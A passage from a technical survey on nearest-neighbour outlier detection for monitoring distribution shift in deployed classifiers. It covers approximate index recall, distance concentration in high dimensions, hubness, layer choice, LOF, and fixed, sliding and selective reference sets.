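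In practice, misses tend to concentrate on certain queries. When Loh and Lee tuned several indexes to an average recall of 99% for 100 neighbours, between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries still missed at least two neighbours. Two misses in 100 hardly change the distance to the K-th neighbour, but they also cite a test of DiskANN in which average recall was 90% and 4.8% of queries found none of their ten true nearest neighbours. *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (2023) constructs sets of a million points on which HNSW finds no true neighbours unless the search list is longer than 10% of the data.

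Recall also depends on K. *Evaluating and Generating Query Workloads for High Dimensional Vector Similarity Search* (2026) gives an example of a query that is harder when searching for one neighbour than for ten, which is consistent with SWINN's results. Engineers should therefore measure recall at the K their monitor uses.

### What calibration with the same index repairs

An engineer usually sets the threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs, for instance so that 1% of those scores exceed it. If the scores come from exhaustive search but the live monitor uses an approximate index, the monitor's scores are higher and it flags more than 1% of ordinary inputs. Calibrating with the same index removes this excess. If the index makes every score 5% too high, for example, the threshold rises from 1.00 to 1.05, an outlier's score rises from 1.03 to 1.08, and all decisions match those of an exact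 search.

The repair fails when errors are uneven, because a few large search errors can raise the threshold enough to hide real outliers. Suppose the true scores of 1,000 ordinary inputs are all below 1, but the search fails badly for 20 of them and returns scores around 3. Flagging only 1% of the inputs, or 10, then requires a threshold of about 3, so an outlier with a true score of 2 goes unnoticed even when the search scores it correctly.

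Low recall on unusual inputs causes a different error. Loh and Lee tuned indexes on stored vectors and then sent them different kinds of queries, such as text descriptions to search for images. Between 51% and 99.6% of these queries fell below 99% recall. In a monitor, an input from a new source could score too high for the same reason, even if it has K neighbours within R. Calibration on ordinary inputs cannot correct this. The error makes a shift easier to notice, but it also causes alarms about harmless new inputs and exaggerates the size of the shift.

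Recall can also fall over time while the threshold stays the same. After five rounds that each replaced 10% of the data, the share of queries below 99% recall rose from 13.5% to 22.3% in one of Loh and Lee's indexes, which groups vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest clusters. In Quake, an index designed for updates, it rose from 7.9% to 17.5%. Scores in such an index would gradually rise even if the inputs had not changed, and a monitor could wrongly report this as drift.

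Some newer methods adjust the search effort for each query. *DARTH* (2025) trains a predictor that stops a search once it has probably reached the desired recall, and it met its targets on 1,000 queries from a different distribution. Loh and Lee's index, PQR-Search, gives a guarantee for every query. It randomly rotates the vectors and stores a short code for each. At one bit per dimension, the code for a 768-dimensional vector takes 96 bytes. After computing some exact distances, the index uses the codes to check vectors in every region and rule out those that are almost certainly too far away, then computes exact distances for the rest.

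PQR-Search keeps the chance of falling below its target recall under a chosen limit, even for unusual queries and after any number of updates, provided that queries and updates don't depend on the secret rotation. In 4,176,000 trials, it missed the target 45 times. A single query took 2.5 times as long as with an HNSW index tuned to 99% average recall.

With any other index, an engineer can measure the error by running an exhaustive search on a random 1% of inputs and comparing the two scores. For a window of 100,000 embeddings, this adds about 1.5 million operations per input, averaged over all inputs.

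## Distances between high-dimensional embeddings and activations

An index can find an input's K-th neighbour quickly, but the distance to that neighbour helps detect outliers only if ordinary inputs lie clearly closer to their neighbours than unusual inputs do. In hundreds of dimensions, all distances may be nearly equal, which can make the two kinds of input hard to tell apart. Whether this happens depends on how the embeddings are spread out, which layer they come from and how the monitor measures distance.

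### Distance concentration

Distance concentration is the tendency of distances to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general condition for it in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999). Let *D* be the distance from a query to a randomly drawn data point. If the variance of *D*/E[*D*] goes to zero as dimensions increase, then for any ε > 0 the farthest of a fixed number of points is almost certainly at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest.

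The proof uses the ratio *D*/E[*D*], which has a mean of 1, so it converges to 1 if its variance goes to zero. The smallest and largest of a fixed number of such ratios then also converge to 1, and so does the largest divided by the smallest.

The inner product of two random unit vectors *x* and *y* with 768 coordinates has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/768, so its standard deviation is 0.036. The distance between them is √(2 − 2*x*·*y*), which is close to √2 − *x*·*y*/√2. This distance averages about 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.036/√2, or about 0.026. In a window of 100,000 such vectors, the nearest one to a new vector is about 1.30 away and the farthest is about 1.52 away.

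No radius works well on data like these. A typical vector has about one neighbour within R = 1.30 and about 700 within R = 1.35. If a point needs at least K = 50 neighbours to be an inlier, this small increase in R turns almost every point from an outlier into an inlier.

Distances concentrate even in fairly few dimensions. When Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that when distances concentrate, a little noise is likely to change which points are closest.

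### Why real embeddings keep more contrast

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that standardised bell-shaped, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data all concentrate at the same rate, but its conclusion that the effect is intrinsic to high-dimensional geometry is too broad. Beyer and colleagues had already constructed a counterexample in which two random numbers, *U*₁ and *U*₂, determine every coordinate through *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*U*₁ + *b*ᵢ*U*₂, with fixed *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. These points lie on a plane, and their distances keep about as much contrast in 100 dimensions as in two.

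Embeddings usually fall between these extremes. For normally distributed data with variance λᵢ along direction *i*, the standard deviation of the distance is roughly 1/√(2*m*) of its mean, where *m* = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is an effective number of directions. If all 768 directions have equal variance, *m* is 768 and the standard deviation is 2.6% of the mean. If 20 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 748 share the rest, *m* is about 25 and the standard deviation is 14% of the mean.

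Clusters also preserve the contrast between near and far points. If ordinary inputs always fall in a cluster, each is much closer to the members of its cluster than to other stored points. Beyer and colleagues warn that the identity of the nearest neighbour means little for a query outside every cluster. Outlier detection is less affected, because a monitor only needs to establish that no stored point is near. Suppose ordinary inputs lie about 0.5 from their neighbours, and an unfamiliar input lies about 1.4 from every stored vector. The unfamiliar input's distances have concentrated around one value, but its score is still far above the ordinary ones.

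Before deploying a monitor, an engineer can check whether near neighbours are much closer than typical points. Beyer and colleagues recommend making this comparison on a sample of real queries. On about 13,500 image colour histograms with 64 dimensions, half of the queries had at least half the data within three times the distance to their tenth neighbour. A more direct check for a monitor is whether held-out ordinary inputs have smaller K-th neighbour distances than inputs known to be unusual.

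### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions along which data vary locally. If doubling a small radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^*d*, the dimension there is *d*. Formally, the pointwise dimension at *x* is the limit of log μ(*x*, *r*)/log *r* as *r* goes to zero, where μ(*x*, *r*) is the probability that a data point falls within *r* of *x*.

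Common estimators of intrinsic dimension use only the distances *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂ ≤ … from a point to its nearest neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimate is the reciprocal of the average of ln(*d*_K/*d*ᵢ) over the first K − 1 neighbours. For the distances 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, with K = 4, the logarithms are 1.61, 0.80 and 0.43. Their average is 0.95, so the estimate is about 1.1. In practice, a program combines the estimates from many points.

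TwoNN uses only the ratio *d*₂/*d*₁. In *d* dimensions this ratio exceeds *t* with probability *t*^(−*d*), so its median is 2^(1/*d*), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.0009 in 768. TwoNN estimates *d* by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the observed ratios and their frequencies. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports close agreement between TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator on its embeddings. However, both methods use the same kind of ratio, so they could share an error.

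Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of real data are often far below the number of coordinates. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) lists estimates of 13.7 for spoken-letter data with 617 features and 8.5 for handwritten-digit data with 216.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual estimators of intrinsic dimension give values that are too low, and that the error grows sharply with the true dimension. Many studies have found that the estimate rises in a network's early layers and then falls. The paper proves that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as most standard layers do. It also finds this rise in the estimates for three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, so the estimates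 do not track even relative changes in the true dimension.

*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator and proves that it converges to the true dimension for any distribution. Convergence describes what happens as the sample grows, so it does not guarantee accuracy in a window of fixed size. A monitor does not need the true dimension, because its accuracy depends on the distances between the stored vectors and new inputs, which an engineer can measure directly.

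### Hubs

Hubness is the tendency of a few points to appear among the K nearest neighbours of very many others. Each point has K nearest neighbours, so the average number of appearances is always K, but in high dimensions the distribution becomes lopsided. Radovanović and colleagues measured its skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, on 10,000 random points with K = 5:

| Dimensions | Uniform data | Bell-shaped data |
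|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 |

A point near the centre of the data is slightly closer than average to every other point. In three dimensions this advantage rarely matters, because most points have much closer neighbours nearby. In 100 dimensions few points have such close neighbours, so the central point becomes a hub, meaning it appears in many other points' nearest-neighbour lists. Scaling bell-shaped data centred on the origin to unit length removes the advantage, since all points are then equally far from the centre. This fits the one exception Radovanović and colleagues saw in their random data, where hubs did not appear with cosine distance on bell-shaped data. They don't expect this exception in most practical settings.

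Hubs also appeared in many of their 50 real data sets. However, they note that hubs do not arise when each point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance, because that relation is mutual. Hubness is therefore mainly a problem for methods that maintain lists of K nearest neighbours. When a hub leaves the window, such a method may have to repair hundreds of lists. An engineer who looks up the nearest stored examples to understand a flag may also keep finding the same hub, even though it has little in common with the flagged inputs.

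### Deep nearest-neighbour detection

In 2022, most distance-based detectors for neural networks modelled each class as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used the K-th neighbour distance instead:

1. Pass the training images through the classifier and store the activation just before the classification layer, scaled to length 1.
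2. Compute the same scaled vector for a new image and find its Euclidean distance to the K-th nearest stored vector.
3. Flag the image if this distance is above a threshold that 95% of ordinary images stay below.

The distance *r* from an input to the K-th nearest of *n* stored points gives an estimate of the density at that input, which in *d* dimensions is roughly proportional to K/(*nr*^*d*). Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier for the estimated density, assuming that out-of-distribution inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region, which is rarely true of real shifts.

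The miss rate below is the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector fails to flag at this threshold, averaged over several test sets. Researchers usually call it FPR95 because they count ordinary images as the positives. Sun and colleagues compared their method with detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the data vary in each direction. They tested ordinary training and contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

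| Training data and network | Training method | Mahalanobis miss rate | K-th neighbour miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs. The nearest-neighbour method performed less well on the ordinary ImageNet network than it appears from the table. ODIN, which uses only the classifier's outputs, missed 56.5% of outliers and had a slightly higher AUROC than the nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour method's results also varied widely with the kind of shift. It missed 11% of close-up pictures of textures but 78% of pictures from a collection of places.

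A small reference set worked nearly as well as the full one. Using a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reducing K from 1,000 to 10 raised the contrastive network's miss rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

### Which layer to use

Sun and colleagues got better results from the activation just before the classification layer than from the output of the projection head, a small extra network used during contrastive training. But the best layer depends on the network. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) searched for unfamiliar objects in driving scenes by scoring each small region of an image. In their two convolutional networks, the third of four stages worked best, probably because it balances fine detail with information about what an object is.

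The other two networks were transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of an image. The vectors inside the attention mechanism worked better than the output of the block around it, by about 20% in one transformer and 55% in the other.

The choice of network mattered even more. On the RoadAnomaly images, neighbour distances in the small ViT had an average precision of 79%, compared with 56% for a score from the same network's outputs. In ResNet-50, the figures were 28% and 29%. Galesso and colleagues found that distances did not collapse to a single value in practice. Training with shorter vectors helped one convolutional network considerably, but the ViT did best at its default length of 384, so high dimension alone does not explain the difference.

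A language model produces a vector for every token at each layer, so anyone building a monitor has to choose a token position as well as a layer. Schulte and Rügamer use the last position because, in the usual left-to-right design, only its vector depends on the whole input. They measured the geometry of these vectors but did not test outlier detection, so their results don't show which layer a language-model monitor should use.

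### Length, direction and variance

Scaling vectors to length 1 can reverse which of two inputs is farther from the training data. Suppose a stored training vector has length 10. An ordinary input has length 20 and points 30 degrees away from it, while an unfamiliar input has length 3 and points 80 degrees away. Without scaling, the ordinary input is 12.4 from the stored vector and the unfamiliar one is 9.9. With scaling, the distances are 0.52 and 1.29, so the unfamiliar input is now farther away.

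Sun and colleagues saw this problem on ImageNet, where ordinary images had longer embeddings than out-of-distribution ones. Scaling the embeddings to unit length cut the miss rate by 61 percentage points. After scaling, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance affects only the threshold. But scaling hides any shift that changes only the length of the embeddings, so a monitor can track length separately.

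The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much embeddings vary in each direction. Its square is (*x* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ), where *x* is the embedding, μ is a class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of embeddings around their class means. The detector usually takes the smallest distance over all classes. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second.

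Whitening makes the same adjustment by transforming the embeddings so that every direction has equal variance. A monitor can then use Euclidean distance. Whitening can reveal outliers in directions where ordinary inputs hardly vary, but it can also amplify noise and make distances more concentrated. In the earlier example, whitening all the data would raise the number of effective directions from 25 to 768 and reduce the variation in distance from 14% to 2.6%.

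In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein show that the Mahalanobis distance also works better when embeddings are scaled to unit length. The standard method assumes that all classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, but in many networks the lengths of embeddings vary far more than this allows. Inputs with short embeddings then get low outlier scores whether or not they resemble the training data, so even single-colour images can go undetected.

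Müller and Hein compared methods on 44 ImageNet models. The average miss rate was 42.5% for the standard Mahalanobis distance, 34.9% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance and 48.9% for the K-th neighbour distance. The scaled Mahalanobis distance beat the K-th neighbour distance on every model. Part of the nearest-neighbour method's earlier lead on ordinarily trained networks may therefore have come from scaling. However, the Mahalanobis method needs class labels for its reference data, and it uses a single mean per class, which can be a poor description of a class with several separate clusters.

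No distance is best for every data set. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty scores on the related task of undoing rotations and other distortions by searching for the version of an input that looks most like the training data. A different distance-based score performed best on each of the four data sets.

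### Projection to fewer dimensions

A random projection multiplies each embedding by a random matrix to obtain a vector with fewer dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that *n* points have a projection to *k* dimensions that changes every squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε, if *k* is at least 4 ln *n*/(ε²/2 − ε³/3). This bound does not depend on the original number of dimensions.

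The Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound is often too weak to help with embeddings. For 100,000 points and ε = 0.1, it requires about 9,900 dimensions, far more than the original vectors' 768. Even ε = 0.5 requires 553. The bound must hold for all of the roughly five billion pairs of points, so most errors are much smaller than ε. A random projection to 128 dimensions typically changes a distance by about 6%.

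Whether a 6% error in distance is acceptable depends on how much the distances differ. For random unit vectors, whose distances vary by only 1.8%, the error would hide the little contrast there is. It does less harm when distances vary by 14%, or when outliers lie twice as far from their neighbours as ordinary inputs do. A random projection approximately preserves distances, so it can save memory and time but cannot add contrast that the embeddings lack.

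### Classes with different densities

A single radius R can fail even when distances have plenty of contrast. Suppose pictures of deer form a dense cluster in which the K-th neighbour is typically 0.2 away, while for pictures of foxes it is typically 0.8 away. With R = 0.5, the monitor flags nearly every fox. With R = 1, it accepts a strange picture that lies 0.7 from the nearest deer, more than three times the typical K-th neighbour distance for deer.

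The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced in 2000, compares a point's density with the density around its neighbours. Its calculation has three steps:

1. The reachability distance from a point *p* to a neighbour *o* is either their actual distance or the K-th neighbour distance of *o*, whichever is larger. This limits random variation among very close points.
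2. The local density of *p* is one divided by its average reachability distance to its K nearest neighbours.
3. The LOF of *p* is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of *p*.

An LOF near 1 means that a point is about as isolated as its neighbours. If the strange picture is 0.7 from all K of its nearest deer, its density is 1/0.7, or 1.4. The deer have a density of about 1/0.2, or 5, so the picture's LOF is about 3.5. A typical fox has an LOF of about 1, so one threshold, such as 2, works for both classes.

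Updating LOF is harder than updating neighbour counts, because one arrival affects points that are not its neighbours. Incremental LOF, from 2007, first finds the stored points that now have the new point among their K nearest and updates their lists and K-th neighbour distances. It then recomputes the local densities that depend on those distances, and finally the LOF of every point whose own density or neighbours' densities have changed. Deletion works the same way. The scores match a full recalculation, and usually only a small part of the window needs updating. Removing a hub takes more computation because it changes many lists. Later versions such as MiLOF and DILOF save memory by replacing old points with a summary or a selected sample.

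LOF can detect outliers less reliably than the plain K-th neighbour distance. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues measured a miss rate of 40.1% for LOF and 11.1% for the plain distance. Contrastive training may make class densities so similar that LOF's density correction has little effect. LOF can also give a high outlier score to an ordinary input just outside a group of near-duplicates, because the input looks isolated by comparison. When class labels or predictions are available, a separate threshold for each class is a simpler alternative.

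### Large and small shifts in the activation

A classifier uses some directions of its last activation more than others. Its final layer multiplies the activation *a* by a weight matrix *W* to produce one score per class. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, *a* has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the scores, although activations still vary along them.

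*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses this fact in a method called ActSub. The method applies singular value decomposition to *W*, which produces perpendicular directions ordered by their effect on the class scores. The decisive part of an activation lies along the directions with the largest effects, and the insignificant part along the rest. ActSub sets the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images.

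The researchers then scored images by their average cosine similarity to the closest training images, using different parts of the activation. Their small shifts are sets of images close to ImageNet but outside its classes, and their large shifts include textures and other more distant images. The AUROCs for ResNet-50 were:

| Part of the activation | Small shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.70 | 0.76 |
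| Whole | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Insignificant | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The insignificant part of the activations detected large shifts best and small shifts worst. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pushes even unfamiliar images towards the known classes along the decisive directions but has little effect along the others.

For small shifts, the decisive part helped only with a different kind of score. ActSub strengthens the largest activations and then computes an energy score, which is high when the classifier gives high scores to its classes. On the decisive part alone, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.85 for small shifts. The full method combines it with the similarity score from the insignificant part and reached 0.84 for small shifts and 0.97 for large ones. A monitor that uses only distance would not get this gain on small shifts.

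The result also depends on the network. In MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, similarity in the insignificant part had an AUROC of 0.96 on textures but only 0.65 on pictures of places. All these tests used image classifiers, so they don't show that the same split would work in a language model.

### Differences the network ignores

If a network gives two inputs the same embedding, the distance between their embeddings is zero however much the inputs differ. Networks often learn to ignore differences that don't affect their training task. For example, a camera-trap classifier trained on artificially brightened and darkened pictures may give a scene nearly the same embedding at any brightness. A monitor that uses this embedding won't detect a gradually dimming lens until the dimming starts to change the embedding.

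This is an advantage when the change is harmless, but a problem when the ignored detail starts to matter, as when zoologists split a species by a marking that the network never needed to distinguish. If a layer discards information, later layers that receive only its output cannot recover it. ActSub can use directions that the final classification layer ignores, but only because earlier layers have kept the information in them.

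Embeddings can also retain differences that do not affect accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They applied deep nearest-neighbour detection with a threshold that flagged about 1% of similar noisy images. The detector flagged 48% to 92% of the clean versions of the simulated images, depending on the training run, although the networks still classified them accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, which the networks classified less accurately.

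The four networks in this comparison differed only in their random starting weights. An engineer who retrains a model therefore has to recalibrate the monitor, and cannot compare raw flag rates from before and after retraining.

A monitor can detect some of the input differences that an embedding does not capture by also using an earlier layer, the raw features or a second network trained for another task. Each added representation can reveal more changes in the inputs, including many that do not affect the deployed model's accuracy.

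## Fixed, sliding and selective reference sets

Whether an input looks isolated depends on the reference set, the stored points that the monitor compares it with. If the set holds the most recent inputs, a flag means that the input is unlike other recent inputs. If it holds a fixed sample of the training data, a flag means that the input is unlike the training data.

A fraud detector should compare new purchases with recent ones. *Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an anomaly relative to the current distribution of the stream. When holiday purchases replace everyday ones, they become normal, and the detector should find the fraudulent ones among them. But a monitor for distribution shift should report the holiday purchases themselves, because the model may never have trained on anything like them.

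### How a window absorbs a new group

Suppose the pictures from a new camera all lie within R of one another and more than R from everything else. When the window holds *m* of them, each has *m* − 1 neighbours, so the monitor flags them only while *m* is at most K. This is why the three points near 8 in the earlier one-dimensional stream were inliers on arrival.

If the new camera supplies a share *p* of the traffic, the window holds about *pn* of its pictures after *n* inputs, up to a maximum of *p*W. The number reaches K after about K/*p* inputs, provided that *p*W is larger than K. With W = 10,000 and K = 50:

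| Share of traffic | Pictures in a full window | Monitor flags the group for |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | the first 50 inputs |
| 10% | 1,000 | the first 500 inputs |
| 1% | 100 | the first 5,000 inputs |
| 0.4% | 40 | as long as the camera runs |

The boundary is a share of about K/W, here 0.5%, but it is slightly imprecise because the number of these pictures in the window varies by chance. At a share of 0.4%, about 7% of them arrive when the window holds at least 50 others, and at 0.6%, about 8% arrive when it holds fewer than 50.

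A group above the boundary causes only about K flags before the monitor stops flagging it, whatever its share of traffic. A group that makes up 1% of traffic causes those 50 flags over 5,000 inputs. If the false-positive rate is also 1%, ordinary inputs cause another 50 in the same period. The flag rate therefore doubles temporarily, then returns to normal even though the new camera is still running.

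A longer window doesn't help by itself. With W = 100,000 and K = 50, the monitor still accepts the 1% group after 5,000 inputs, and the boundary falls to 0.05%. Raising K to 500 as well restores the boundary to 0.5%, and the monitor then flags the group for 50,000 inputs. But with a large K, the monitor also permanently flags any legitimate group that makes up less than K/W of the traffic.

For a loose group, in which each member has only a fraction *q* of the others within R, the boundary rises to K/(*q*W). With *q* = 0.1, the group needs more than 5% of the traffic before the monitor accepts its typical members.

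Video surveillance has long had the same problem. Many systems detect moving objects by comparing each frame with a model of the background, which they keep updating. *Maintenance of Blind Background Model for Robust Object Detection* (Shimada, Yoshinaga and Taniguchi, 2011) points out that when a moving object stops, such a system gradually learns it as background and no longer detects it.

### Why slow drift may never cause a flag

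If each input in a stream of single numbers is larger than the last by a small step *v*, the earlier neighbours of a new input are the last R/*v* inputs. When R/*v* is at least K, a monitor with a long enough window never flags anything. With R = 1, K = 50 and *v* = 0.001, every new input has 1,000 neighbours. By the time a window of 10,000 inputs has been fully replaced, the stream has moved by ten times R without a flag.

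If the reference set is instead fixed as the 10,000 inputs before a certain moment, the *n*-th input after that moment has about 1,000 − *n* neighbours in it, so the monitor flags every input from about the 950th on. Real inputs also scatter around their average, which changes these numbers but not the principle.

Comparing whole windows rather than single inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which studies drift in e-commerce data, describes one variant that compares the current window with the previous one and another that compares each new batch with a fixed sample from before the drift. In the stream above, the averages of two adjacent windows of 1,000 inputs differ by 1 however far the stream has moved, but the difference from a fixed sample keeps growing.

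*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that the drift an observer perceives depends on the choice of windows and not necessarily on the process that generates the data. In the paper's example, the average of a bell-shaped distribution rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. An observer who splits this period in the middle compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and so sees only half the true change. A split near one end represents the distribution at that end well but the distribution at the other end badly.

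This objection is weaker for a deployed model than for a stream in general, because the training data provide a natural reference. The engineer still has to choose how much recent data to compare with it.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* also lists growing windows, which start at a fixed moment and keep every later point. These work badly for a distance-based monitor because no point ever leaves, so any tight group counts as normal once it has K members, however rare it is.

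### Using two reference sets side by side

A fixed reference set can become outdated. If a park replaces all its cameras and the classifier still works well on the new pictures, the monitor may go on flagging nearly every picture. A second change, such as a cracked lens, would then be hard to find among the flags.

A monitor can avoid this by comparing each input with both a fixed training sample and a sliding window. The two results have four possible combinations:

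| Compared with training data | Compared with recent inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| inlier | inlier | an ordinary input |
| outlier | outlier | a one-off oddity, or an early member of a new group |
| outlier | inlier | a shift that the window has already absorbed |
| inlier | outlier | a familiar kind of input that has become rare or is just returning |

For the camera with 1% of the traffic, both comparisons flag about 50 pictures during the first 5,000 inputs. After that, only the comparison with training data flags them, and it continues to flag one input in 100 for as long as the camera runs. This change from two comparisons to one shows that the flags have a recurring source. One-off oddities don't produce it, and neither does slow drift, which only the training comparison flags from the start.

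The last combination occurs, for example, when a fox appears after months with almost none. The classifier can already recognise foxes, so a single flag is no cause for concern, but a run of them suggests that old conditions are returning. Adding the second comparison doesn't help with the hard winter described earlier, because the remaining foxes still have plenty of neighbours in both sets.

The second search adds little computation. The fixed set never changes, so its index needs no insertions or deletions, and a small sample may be enough. Sun and colleagues lost very little accuracy when they used only 1% of the ImageNet training images. Each set needs its own threshold, because neighbour counts depend on how many points the set contains.

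The comparison with training data should keep flagging new inputs until someone has checked how the model performs on them. If the model works well on these inputs, or after it has been retrained on them, the engineer can add a sample of them to the fixed set, and the flags will stop.

Combining two time scales is an old idea. In *Non-parametric Background Subtraction*, Elgammal, Harwood and Davis studied short-term and long-term models of the background in surveillance video, because no single update rate suited every change in a scene. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues keep a static detector trained on historical data and adjust its parameters for inputs that don't fit.

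### Letting old points fade

A sliding window gives each point full weight until it leaves the window. *SDOstream* (Hartl, Iglesias and Zseby, 2020) instead reduces a point's weight gradually. It stores a fixed number of past points, called observers, and scores a new point by its median distance to the *x* closest active observers.

Each observer has a weight that measures how much of the recent stream lies near it. For every new point, the program multiplies all weights by *f* = e^(−1/T) and then adds 1 to the weights of the *x* observers closest to the point. With T = 10,000, a point's contribution falls to 37% of its original value after 10,000 more points and to 5% after 30,000. The program ignores the observers with the lowest weights when it computes scores.

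From time to time, a new point becomes an observer and replaces an old one. The program divides each observer's weight by the largest weight possible at its age and removes the observer with the lowest ratio. If it compared the weights alone, it would keep removing new observers, which have had no time to build up weight. On average, the number of replacements in T inputs equals the number of observers.

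An observer in a region that the stream revisits can survive much longer than T inputs, so SDOstream can recognise a returning pattern that a window would have dropped. It still adapts quickly to new clusters. Hartl and colleagues tested it with T set to 10,000 on a synthetic stream of 100,000 points in which two of six clusters appeared only halfway through. SDOstream at first scored the new clusters as outliers, but its AUROC rose steeply after another 1,000 to 2,000 points and was back to normal after about 4,000.

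Absorption takes fewer than T inputs because the score is a median, which becomes small once just over half of the *x* closest active observers lie in the new cluster. In this test, about one incoming point in 20 became an observer, so the program had replaced only 50 to 100 observers when the scores recovered. The recovery counts as an improvement here because the test labels the new clusters as normal, but in a shift monitor it would remove the evidence of a shift.

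### Admitting only points that look normal

Another design keeps outliers out of the reference set. *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) first trains a small network to compress normal records into vectors, then stores *N* of these vectors in a memory. It scores each new record by its distance to the nearest stored vectors. The new vector replaces the oldest one in the memory only if the record's score is below a threshold β.

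A single wrongly admitted record can corrupt such a memory. Suppose β is 1, the score is the distance to the nearest vector in the memory, and attack records lie 10 away from all normal records but only 0.1 from one another. If one attack record gets in, the next scores 0.1 and gets in as well. Each further attack record replaces an older normal one, until the memory may contain only attacks.

Averaging over several neighbours makes it harder for one wrongly admitted attack record to let in others. With three equally weighted neighbours, the second attack record scores (0.1 + 10 + 10)/3, or 6.7, and stays out of the memory. The first leaves when it becomes the oldest entry. The attacks can spread only if three of them get in by mistake.

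Bhatia and colleagues tested this by planting one attack record in the memory at the start of a stream of network connections. With a loose threshold, the AUROC was 0.771 when only the nearest neighbour counted and 0.888 when three neighbours counted equally. With a better threshold, the figures rose to 0.933 and 0.965. The better threshold therefore prevented more of the damage than averaging over three neighbours did.

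A strict threshold has the opposite fault, because it also keeps out legitimate changes. On another set of network records, the AUROC was 0.980 with β = 1 but 0.938 with β at 0.1 or below, the same as when the memory never changed. Averaging over neighbours at β = 1 also lowered it, to between 0.936 and 0.939. This is probably because averaging raises the scores of new records, so fewer of them score low enough to enter the memory.

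The lock-out is complete if a monitor uses the K-neighbour test and stores only inliers. The first picture from a new camera has no neighbours, so the monitor flags it and doesn't store it. The monitor then flags every later picture from that camera for the same reason. But under slow drift, each input has enough neighbours among those that came just before it, so the monitor stores it and the memory moves along with the stream. A selective memory therefore treats an abrupt change much as a fixed sample does, but it can't replace the fixed sample in a shift monitor because it absorbs slow drift much as a sliding window does.

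The size of the memory determines how long old data remain. Bhatia and colleagues consider a bell-shaped distribution in *d* dimensions with standard deviation σ, whose centre moves by at least α per input. After about 2σ√*d*/α inputs, it hardly overlaps with the original. For σ = 1, *d* = 100 and α = 0.01, this takes 2,000 inputs. They recommend a memory that holds fewer inputs than this, so that outdated points can't make a new anomaly look normal. In their tests, the best size varied greatly between data sets. On one, AUROC was highest with 256 vectors and much lower with 1,024. On another, it was highest with 16,384, the largest size they tried.

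*PROTON* (2026), a detector for medical images, keeps a queue of recent embeddings for each class and adds a new embedding only if the model gives some class a high enough probability. Unlike a distance threshold, this rule can admit a new group if the model confidently assigns it to a known class. This avoids the lock-out when the model is right, but the queue also admits unfamiliar images that the model confidently misclassifies.

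### Storing suspected outliers

Several recent methods also build up a store of suspected out-of-distribution inputs during deployment and treat new inputs that resemble them with more suspicion. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, do this without changing the classifier:

1. Before deployment, the program takes several random crops of each training image and keeps the one that the classifier is most confident about. It stores the embeddings of the most confident half in each class.
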